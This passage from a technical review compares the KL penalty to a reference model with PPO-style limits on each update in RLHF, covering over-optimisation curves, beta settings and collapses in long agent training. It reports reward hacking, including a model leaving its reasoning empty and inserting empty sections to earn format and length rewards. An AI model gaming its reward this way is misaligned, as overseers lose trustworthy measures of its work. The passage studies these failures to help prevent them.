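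The KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score. Across penalty strengths, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against distance, much like early stopping. The tilt formula predicts this for exact steps, since an unpenalised run passes through the policy at which the penalised run settles.

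At a given divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores, probably because less of their divergence came from changes that did not affect the reward model's score. Their gold scores were no higher, so the gap between the two scores was wider. Gao and colleagues then set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

They also pointed to the limit on each update. PPO's objective discourages each round from moving far from a recent policy, which slows divergence from the initial one. In their runs, this indirect effect seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty on divergence from the initial policy, and they said they did not know why. Without a penalty, that divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as expected when successive updates point in the same direction. This means that a slower run only postpones the peak.

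Their result is narrower than its reputation suggests. It comes from one policy size, one proxy size and mostly default PPO settings, and they warned that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. It also concerns the best point along a run. Early stopping finds that point only if someone can measure the gold score, while a KL penalty stops the policy without that measurement, at a point that depends on β. This is a practical advantage when the reward is learned and there is no reliable test of quality, but a plot of the best achievable gold score doesn't show it.

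Later work extended the curve to methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences, and Gao et al.'s formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence. Weak models and models trained under tight KL budgets relied more on simple features, especially answer length. Keeping a policy close to the reference model may therefore limit it to shallow improvements. Correcting the objective for length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not eliminate over-optimisation.

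### Weaker anchors and better reward models

If the peak moves outwards with a better reward model, the best β should be smaller. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found this in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, where they used PPO to train Tülu 2 13B, an open model fine-tuned from Llama 2, with β between 0.01 and 0.05. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, average performance over 11 benchmarks dropped sharply as β fell. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, it dropped much less and was highest at a smaller β. They chose 0.0325 for the larger reward models and 0.05 for the smaller ones.

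The average combines benchmarks that responded differently to β. Scores on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the answers, were highest at the lowest β, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell. The reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so a weaker KL penalty let the policy fit those preferences more closely. Anyone who tuned β on AlpacaEval 2 alone would have removed most of the penalty and missed the drop in mathematics accuracy.

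Longer training had a similar effect. When they continued the best run for three passes over the prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving, but accuracy on mathematics problems peaked after one pass and accuracy on a test of following precise instructions peaked after half a pass. Lowering β and adding steps both push the policy further toward high reward, and both harmed some of the same skills. This agrees with the finding by Gao's team that a KL penalty and early stopping have much the same effect.

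The team did not rescale the reward scores, which weakens the comparison between reward models. If the 70-billion-parameter model's scores had a different spread, the same β would allow a different tilt, so some of the apparent robustness could come from the scale of the scores. Ivison and colleagues report that their PPO runs were not very sensitive to the range of the scores, so scale is less likely to explain the whole effect.

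### Clipping removed, anchor kept

The main test of removing the limit on each policy update is *Back to Basics* (2024), which argues that RLHF can use REINFORCE, a simpler ancestor of PPO. In its PPO runs, clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time per batch on average, with every dataset and base model tried, so the policy was changing slowly from one round to the next. Removing clipping and then the probability ratio, which with λ = 1 leaves the basic policy gradient, slightly improved performance.

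Removing the limit directly is better evidence than the 5% figure, because a limit that seldom acts can still be essential. In the stability test by Qi's team, blocking at most 0.5% of updates was enough to prevent a collapse. *Back to Basics* shows that the rare large updates did no lasting harm in ordinary RLHF, with a reward model and short, fresh batches.

That conclusion does not carry over to the mathematics runs described earlier, some of which collapsed or lost accuracy without a limit. Those runs differ from the 2024 ones in having longer responses, rewards that a program checks, and samples that may come from a slightly different policy than the one in training. Any of these differences could make an otherwise harmless large update damaging.

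Ivison and colleagues' 2024 runs set a clipping range of 0.2, but clipping never acted because they took only one gradient step per batch, using all 64 prompts. The KL penalty and the learning rate were the only restraints on the policy. When the team made several passes over each batch, clipping could act, but training became unstable.

The learning rate limits the update more strictly than it appears to. The team used a version of Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient, and with their settings one step moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate. At a rate of one in a million, about 950 steps could move no parameter by more than roughly 0.001. Removing clipping from such a run therefore removes only one of several limits on the update.

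### No anchor when a program checks the answer

Many recipes with checkable rewards limit each policy update but omit the KL penalty to a reference model, as verl's defaults and the Kimi recipes do. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), which trains agents that work through a computer's command line, uses clipped PPO with a KL coefficient of zero. In its appendix, *Terminal-RSI* derives the optimum of the KL-penalized objective and states that this objective differs from the one it trains on.

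A checkable reward stays valid on unfamiliar text, which makes the anchor less necessary but doesn't explain why it would do harm. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the anchored optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β):

| β | Success rate at the optimum, from a start of 1% | From a start of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
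| 0.04 | nearly 100% | 99.999% |

At β = 0.04, a common value for GRPO, the optimal policy under the KL penalty loses almost no accuracy, even on problems that the starting model very rarely solves, so the penalized optimum does not limit accuracy much on these problems.

Response length is probably the obstacle. The ideal policy only shifts probability from wrong answers to right ones, and going from a 1% chance of a right answer to certainty gives a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A real network also changes its wording throughout the response as it learns. Suppose it diverges by 0.05 nats per token, the lower end of the best range in the LoRA study. A 200-token chat answer then has a divergence of 10 nats, and with β = 0.04 the penalty is 0.4. For 8,000 tokens of reasoning, the divergence is 400 nats and the penalty is 16, although the largest possible reward is 1. Keeping that penalty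 below 1 would require a β under 0.0025.

This arithmetic fits the very small coefficients in the long reasoning runs by DeepSeek and NVIDIA. It also fits what Shah's team found, that raising β from 0.05 towards 1 lowered scores on mathematics. It would not justify dropping the KL penalty to the reference model on tasks with short answers, even if a program checks the answers.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) includes a KL penalty with β = 1 as a stress test. The paper counts how many successful groups of samples a run needs, and it compares 13 recipes with 70 small training runs each. The fitted relationship kept its slope in ten of the recipes but became steeper under the KL penalty. Dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation offset the penalty's effect, so runs with both changes needed about as many successful groups as runs with neither. This makes sense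 if the rewards are 0 or 1, because their standard deviation is then at most 0.5. The division therefore at least doubles the advantages, which has the same effect as at least halving β.

### A collapse without the anchor

Removing the KL penalty doesn't always work, even with a reward that a program can check. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) trained models to answer questions about spatial layouts. It cites two 2025 papers, by Yu and colleagues and by Meng and colleagues, that recommend removing the penalty for better performance. In its own experiments, removing the penalty easily led to a collapse, and a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented one. The paper suggests that the type of problem may be responsible, but it did not test this.

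Such a small coefficient could still matter through the spikes in GRPO's k3 penalty that may have stalled NVIDIA's runs. The penalty would then have little effect on ordinary drift and act only when the policy is about to stop producing a token. If this explanation is right, the effect of a tiny β depends on whether those tokens were worth keeping.

The same study ran into reward hacking. Some responses left the reasoning section empty and gave only an answer, which still passed the format check. When the team added a reward for length, the model inserted extra empty sections, which increased that reward. Even when a program checks answers reliably, worthless responses can earn reward if the other parts of the reward are easy to exploit. The KL penalty is then useful again to guard against this, although a coefficient of 0.0001 is too small to do much.

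### Collapse in long agent tasks

Agents that use tools produce even longer sequences. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.5 9B on 13,565 command-line tasks, with up to 65,536 tokens and 64 tool calls per attempt, and limited each update with DPPO. To improve stability, they also raised the group size to 32 attempts per task and kept the model's output layer in 32-bit precision, which narrows the gap between the generating and training engines. The policy's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks, rose from 20.5% to 29.6%.

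With the same recipe, training on some other datasets collapsed later in the run. DPPO's limit on each update didn't prevent this, as one would expect if the damage builds up over many updates that each stay within the limit. The team evaluated the policy every 100 steps and reported the checkpoint that scored highest on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier set of tasks. This is a form of early stopping, and it partly substitutes for an anchor. It requires a more trustworthy measure of quality than a learned reward, such as tasks with automatic tests.

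The choice of checkpoint also affects the reported numbers. *Terminal-RSI* warns that repeated selection with feedback from the final benchmark makes it hard to tell learning from adaptation to the test. The Terminal-Bench Lite scores in the 2026 study are vulnerable to this problem because the checkpoint was selected on the same benchmark, while the Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores are less so. A comparison between recipes with and without an anchor would be fairer if it reported the whole training curve, since choosing the best checkpoint hides most of the difference between a run that stabilizes and one that peaks and collapses.

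### What varies between the experiments

No study in this section tested all four combinations of using or omitting the anchor and the step limit on the same task. The tests under learned rewards mostly removed the anchor and kept clipping, *Back to Basics* did the reverse, and the recent recipes without an anchor rarely include a matching run with one. This matters because the terms may substitute for each other. An anchor that pulls the policy back could make a large update harmless, which would explain why clipping seemed unnecessary in 2024 and essential in some runs without an anchor. The published results are consistent with this explanation but can't separate it from the effects of response length or stale samples.

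KL divergence is also a poor scale for comparing methods. Gao's team compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Its divergence from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 10 nats even at n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for the same gain in the gold score. A policy can also change in ways that don't affect the reward, which adds divergence without any optimisation. The 27 nats at which PPO peaked for Wang's team and the 39 nats for GRPO are therefore not estimates of a single safe distance, and another project could not adopt either figure as its own limit.

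## Common confusions between the two terms, and tests that separate them

To apply these results, an engineer has to know whether a recipe penalizes divergence from a reference model, limits each policy update, or does both. Published descriptions often make this unclear, because researchers use the same names and symbols for both restraints and log the two divergences under nearly identical labels. Most of the resulting confusions start from something true.

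### A trust region around what?

Two books from 2026 use "trust region" for the anchor penalty. Ghoshana Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (not the 2024 survey of the same title) states, "The KL term is the trust region of RLHF", and introduces PPO's clipped ratio in the next section. Zhilin Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the penalty a statistical role, keeping the policy near text on which the reward model was trained, and an algorithmic role as a "trust-region penalty". Later in the chapter, Zhao describes clipping as a limit on update size.

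The KL penalty can reasonably be called a trust region, which in optimisation is a neighbourhood within which a solver relies on an approximation. Wang and colleagues point out that, with a suitable coefficient, the penalised RLHF objective is the Lagrangian form of a problem with such a neighbourhood around the reference model, π_ref. But the limit on each update sets a neighbourhood around the current policy, π_t, and the two rest on different approximations. Near π_ref, training relies on the reward model, because the human comparisons mostly covered similar text. Near π_t, it relies on the surrogate objective, because the samples came from π_t. The region around π_t can move with the policy because fresh samples arrive every round, but the region around π_ref can't safely move until someone collects new comparisons.

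He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, use the same term for the neighbourhoods of the reference model and the current policy π_t. They argue that every update must stay in the intersection of the two, which shrinks as the policy moves away from its starting point. This description fits a single round at most. The penalty to the reference model grows with divergence but sets no boundary, and the region around π_t moves between rounds, so a policy outside it in one round may be inside it ten rounds later.

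Other uses of "trust region" are looser still. Rane and colleagues put "A Differentiable Trust Region" in their title but explain in the text that their method adds no formal trust-region constraint. Lambert has a slide headed "The trust region / KL pen. is moving on", about the anchor penalty disappearing from recent recipes, but his next slide describes DPPO's limit as a trust region on the sampling distribution. He cites GLM-5, a 2026 language model whose developers removed the anchor penalty to speed up learning but still limit each update by masking the gradients of tokens that have moved too far from the sampling policy.

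An engineer who calls the anchor "the trust region" may make the mistake of raising β when updates swing wildly. The penalty has no effect on the first gradient step from the reference model, and a larger β can make the swings worse. In the idealised frozen update with η = 0.5, raising β from 1 to 5 takes ηβ from 0.5 to 2.5, past the point where the update stops converging. The tilt then swings further and further around its target of 0.2, going 0.5, −0.25, 0.875 and so on.

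Raising β can sometimes help. Lambert, a co-author of the *Tmax* recipe for terminal agents, reports that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and the final recipe set β to zero. The instabilities grew once a task took more than 10 assistant turns and did not appear below 5. Lambert attributes them to drift from the sampling policy μ, caused by long trajectories, delayed samples and mismatched engines. A lower learning rate or a limit on the distance from μ addresses that drift without changing the policy training aims for.

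### Clipping and the distance from the starting point

In *KL divergence or trust region?*, a thread on DeepLearning.AI's course forum, a learner recalls a video in which PPO's trust region kept the updated model close to the initial one, and asks why the course also adds a KL penalty to do this. One reply says that the trust region applies to the PPO policy and not to the language model. That can't be the answer, because in RLHF the policy is the language model. The learner nearly points this out by asking whether, if small movements of the policy are small changes to the model, the two restraints do the same thing.

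Limits on each policy update keep the policy near the starting model over one round or a short run of small steps. But the clipped ratio contains no information about the starting model, and small steps in one direction add up. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* explains that clipping restricts the change from a recent policy, but after enough rounds the policy can still reach a region where it exploits the reward.

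Tightening the clip range can appear to stop reward hacking when it hasn't. In the earlier example with an ordinary answer, a good answer and an exploit, the true value peaks at a tilt of 3 and is negative at a tilt of 6. Suppose training has no anchor and takes idealised steps.

| Step size η | Rounds | Tilt | Average true value | Share of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 | 6 | −0.15 | 57% |
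| 0.05 | 60 | 3 | 0.79 | 5.7% |
| 0.05 | 120 | 6 | −0.15 | 57% |

Halving η halved the training speed, so the same failure appears 60 rounds later. An engineer who compares only the 60-round runs would wrongly conclude that the smaller step fixed the problem. Narrowing a clip range slows training less predictably than halving η, and has no effect if the program takes one optimiser step per batch. Running the apparently fixed configuration for twice as long is an easy check.

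### Penalty or constraint

The restraint towards the reference model and the restraint towards the current policy can each be a soft penalty or a hard limit. Most RLHF programs use a penalty for the first and a limit for the second. He and colleagues describe standard practice as a KL penalty against the supervised model plus clipping towards the current policy. A reader of that description could easily conclude that the first is always a penalty and the second always a limit.

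| Centre | Penalty | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| π_ref | standard RLHF with a fixed β | a KL budget, which Ziegler's 8-nat target approximates by adjusting β |
| π_t | PPO's KL-penalty version | TRPO's constraint; TROLL's projection |

Switching between a penalty and a hard limit (moving along a row) changes how training proceeds, and changing the centre (moving down a column) changes where it ends. In the yes/no example, the first penalised step with η = 0.2 covers 0.005 nats, and a hard limit of 0.005 nats gives the same step. From a "yes" probability of 0.8, the next step reaches 0.830 with the penalty and 0.839 with the limit, but both continue until the policy always answers "yes". If the centre is π_ref instead, a budget of 0.193 nats and a penalty with β = 0.72 both stop at 0.8.

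Clipping fits only loosely in the bottom right cell, since it removes an incentive without enforcing a bound. He et al. treat it as equivalent to a KL penalty towards π_t, which is true only for the special per-sample penalty described earlier. Their experiment does suggest that the two can substitute for each other. They trained models with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness data, using KL penalties towards both the starting model and π_t, with and without clipping, and had Qwen2-72B-Instruct compare answers to 1,000 test prompts.

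| Version | Average reward | Win rate against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 9.07 | – |
| Both penalties, no clipping | 9.52 | 58.5% |
| Both penalties and clipping | 9.58 | 60.4% |

Once the program penalised divergence from π_t, clipping added little.

### One name, several quantities

He et al. give β a third meaning, an overall strength that multiplies both penalties, so raising it keeps the policy closer to the reference model and also makes each update smaller. They also write ε for both the clip range and a KL threshold, and π_ref for the supervised model in one equation and a moving mixture of two policies in another.

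In DPO, the anchor coefficient β multiplies the margin, as Zhao notes. The margin is how much the policy has raised the log odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. If people prefer a response 73% of the time, the loss is lowest when β times the margin equals 1. That takes a margin of 10 at β = 0.1 but only 1 at β = 1, so a larger β still keeps the policy closer to the reference. Zhao also calls β an "alignment-strength" parameter, which a reader could easily take to mean that a larger β moves the policy further from the reference.

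Confusing the two meanings of "target KL" causes the most trouble. Lambert presents PPO's adaptive penalty as an older form of the controller used by Ziegler's team and writes β for the coefficient in both. Both methods measure a divergence, compare it with a target, and adjust the coefficient, but PPO measures the divergence between the policies before and after an update, while Ziegler's team measures the policy's divergence from the reference model.

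| | PPO's adaptive penalty | Ziegler's controller |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence measured | from π_t to the updated policy | from the current policy to π_ref |
| Targets in the original experiments | 0.003 to 0.03 nats per action | 6 to 10 nats per 24-token response |
| Largest change to the coefficient in one round | doubling or halving | 2% |
| What the coefficient controls | the size of the next step | the policy that training aims for |

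If someone copied a target of 0.01 nats from a PPO paper into a controller for the KL penalty to the reference model, the model would barely change, and they might wrongly blame the reward model. For normally distributed scores, the best policy at 0.01 nats improves the average score by only 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 4 at a target of 8 nats. Conversely, if PPO's adaptive penalty rule used a target of 8 nats, every update would fall far below the target, and the rule would halve its coefficient each time. After ten rounds, the coefficient would be about a thousandth of its original value.

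The name of a program component may not show which term it refers to, either. TRL, an open-source training library, had a class called `AdaptiveKLController` until a rewrite removed it. The class implemented the rule for the KL penalty to the reference model, but its name doesn't indicate that.

### Direction and units

Lambert calls the anchor penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), a "reverse KL" because the samples come from the policy being trained, but He et al. call the same quantity a "forward KL". Writing out the formula avoids this ambiguity.

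The order of the arguments in a KL term doesn't show which restraint it is either, as the comparison with TRPO showed. He and colleagues put π_t first in the step limit when they write out the objective of PPO-based RLHF, but second in their own.

Units cause more trouble in practice. Lambert's sample code computes a quantity called `kl_approx`, and Bista's computes one called `approx_kl`.

| | `kl_approx` (Lambert) | `approx_kl` (Bista) |
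|---|---|---|
| Formula | log π − log π_ref | log π_t − log π |
| Combined over tokens by | adding | averaging |
| Value for the earlier three-token response | 1.2 | −0.10 |

Lambert's value is measured at sampling and gives the drift from the starting model per response. Bista's is measured after one epoch and gives the size of one update per token. An engineer who compared the two curves would be comparing different quantities.

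The KL penalty to the reference model is summed over tokens, so it falls unevenly within a response. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) analyzes this effect in reasoning models by splitting a response into attempts at a solution and short decisions about whether to stop or try again. An attempt's penalty grows with its length, while a decision's stays roughly constant. At 0.05 nats per token and β = 0.04, a 500-token attempt incurs a penalty of 1.0, equal to the reward for a correct answer, and a one-token decision incurs 0.002. Clipping applies the same limits to each token's probability ratio in attempts and decisions.

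Subtracting the average per-token divergence from a response's score, instead of the sum, has the same effect as dividing β by the length of the response. For a 500-token response, a β of 0.05 copied from a recipe that uses the sum is equivalent to a β of 0.0001.

### Three questions to ask of any restraint

*Which copy of the model is in the denominator?* Rane and colleagues use separate notation for two ratios. The first divides the sampling policy's probability by the frozen reference's and goes into the reward. The second divides the trained policy's probability by the sampling policy's and goes into the loss. The sampling policy appears in both, so the way to tell them apart is to check whether it is in the numerator or the denominator.

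One test is whether the model copy used to compute the KL ever changes, though the word "frozen" doesn't settle this. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes its reference policy as frozen, but uses the supervised model in the first iteration and the previously fine-tuned checkpoint in later ones. The reference is therefore fixed within each iteration and changes between iterations.

One test is whether a term's coefficient changes where a converged run ends up. At convergence, the policy π equals any copy that follows it, such as π_t, so (1/η) · log(π/π_t) becomes (1/η) · log 1, which is zero, and η drops out. The term β · log(π/π_ref) remains, so β still affects the end point. The same test can be run as an experiment on a small task with a known reward, by training once with the original coefficient and once with double that value until both runs stop changing. Short runs can mislead,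 as in the earlier example where doubling β hardly changed the tilt after 200 rounds.

### A reference that mixes two policies

He and colleagues prove that their two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty of strength β towards a mixture,

π_0^α · π_t^(1−α), up to normalisation,

where π_0 is the starting model and α is between 0 and 1. They describe this mixture as a reference that moves towards better policies as training goes on. Asking which copy is in the denominator gives an ambiguous answer: both are. Asking whether it changes gives "partly".

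The convergence test sets π_t = π, which removes the part of the penalty that follows the policy and leaves αβ · log(π/π_0). The objective therefore contains an anchor of strength αβ and a step limit with 1/η = (1 − α)β. At β = 0.1, the final tilt, 1/(αβ), is 20 if α is 0.5 and 100 if α is 0.1. So α sets the strength of the anchor as well as the balance between the two regularisers, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 weakens the anchor fivefold.

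They explain their results by saying that the moving mixture lets the policy reach high-reward regions that the starting model barely supports. With exact steps, though, the policy still converges to the starting model tilted by the reward, which is the same policy a standard anchor with coefficient αβ would reach. A weaker anchor alone wouldn't explain the higher reward they report at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Better optimisation during training seems the more likely cause.

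The practical algorithm in the paper, DAR, has no visible penalty at all. It fine-tunes the model on its own responses, weighting each by

(π_0/π_t)^α · exp(A/β)

where A is the response's advantage. A response that is now ten times as likely as under the starting model gets 0.32 times the weight when α = 0.5. Here π_t is the denominator, but only π_0 holds the policy back in the long run. With α = 0 the ratio disappears, and the tilt grows without limit.

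### A fixed reference with a shrinking coefficient

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two ways of relaxing the KL penalty to the reference model. One resets the reference to the current policy at each iteration and keeps β fixed, while the other keeps the original reference and uses β/i in iteration i. If every iteration converges, both methods produce the same policy in iteration i, which is the original reference reweighted by exp(i·r/β), where r is the reward.

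The schedule would count as an anchor under the tests of which model is in the denominator and whether that model changes, because the reference is the starting model throughout. But the coefficient shrinks towards zero, so the policy settles only when it always gives the highest-scoring response, and the initial β affects only how quickly it gets there. Over many iterations, the schedule restrains the policy no more than resetting the reference does.

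In the experiments, the schedule clearly improved on a fixed β but did not match resets. The paper's explanation is that resets hold the policy near the good region found in the previous iteration, which the schedule doesn't ensure. This is plausible, because a policy far from its starting point can change a great deal while staying at the same distance from it. Such a change raises a penalty towards the last checkpoint but not one towards the starting model. More steps between resets also improved the trade-off between divergence and a gold reward.

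These runs succeeded with resets while using a learned reward, which is evidence against the advice to keep the reference fixed when the reward is learned. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the tilt keeps growing under both methods, and a run that stops before reward exploits dominate can't show what happens afterwards.
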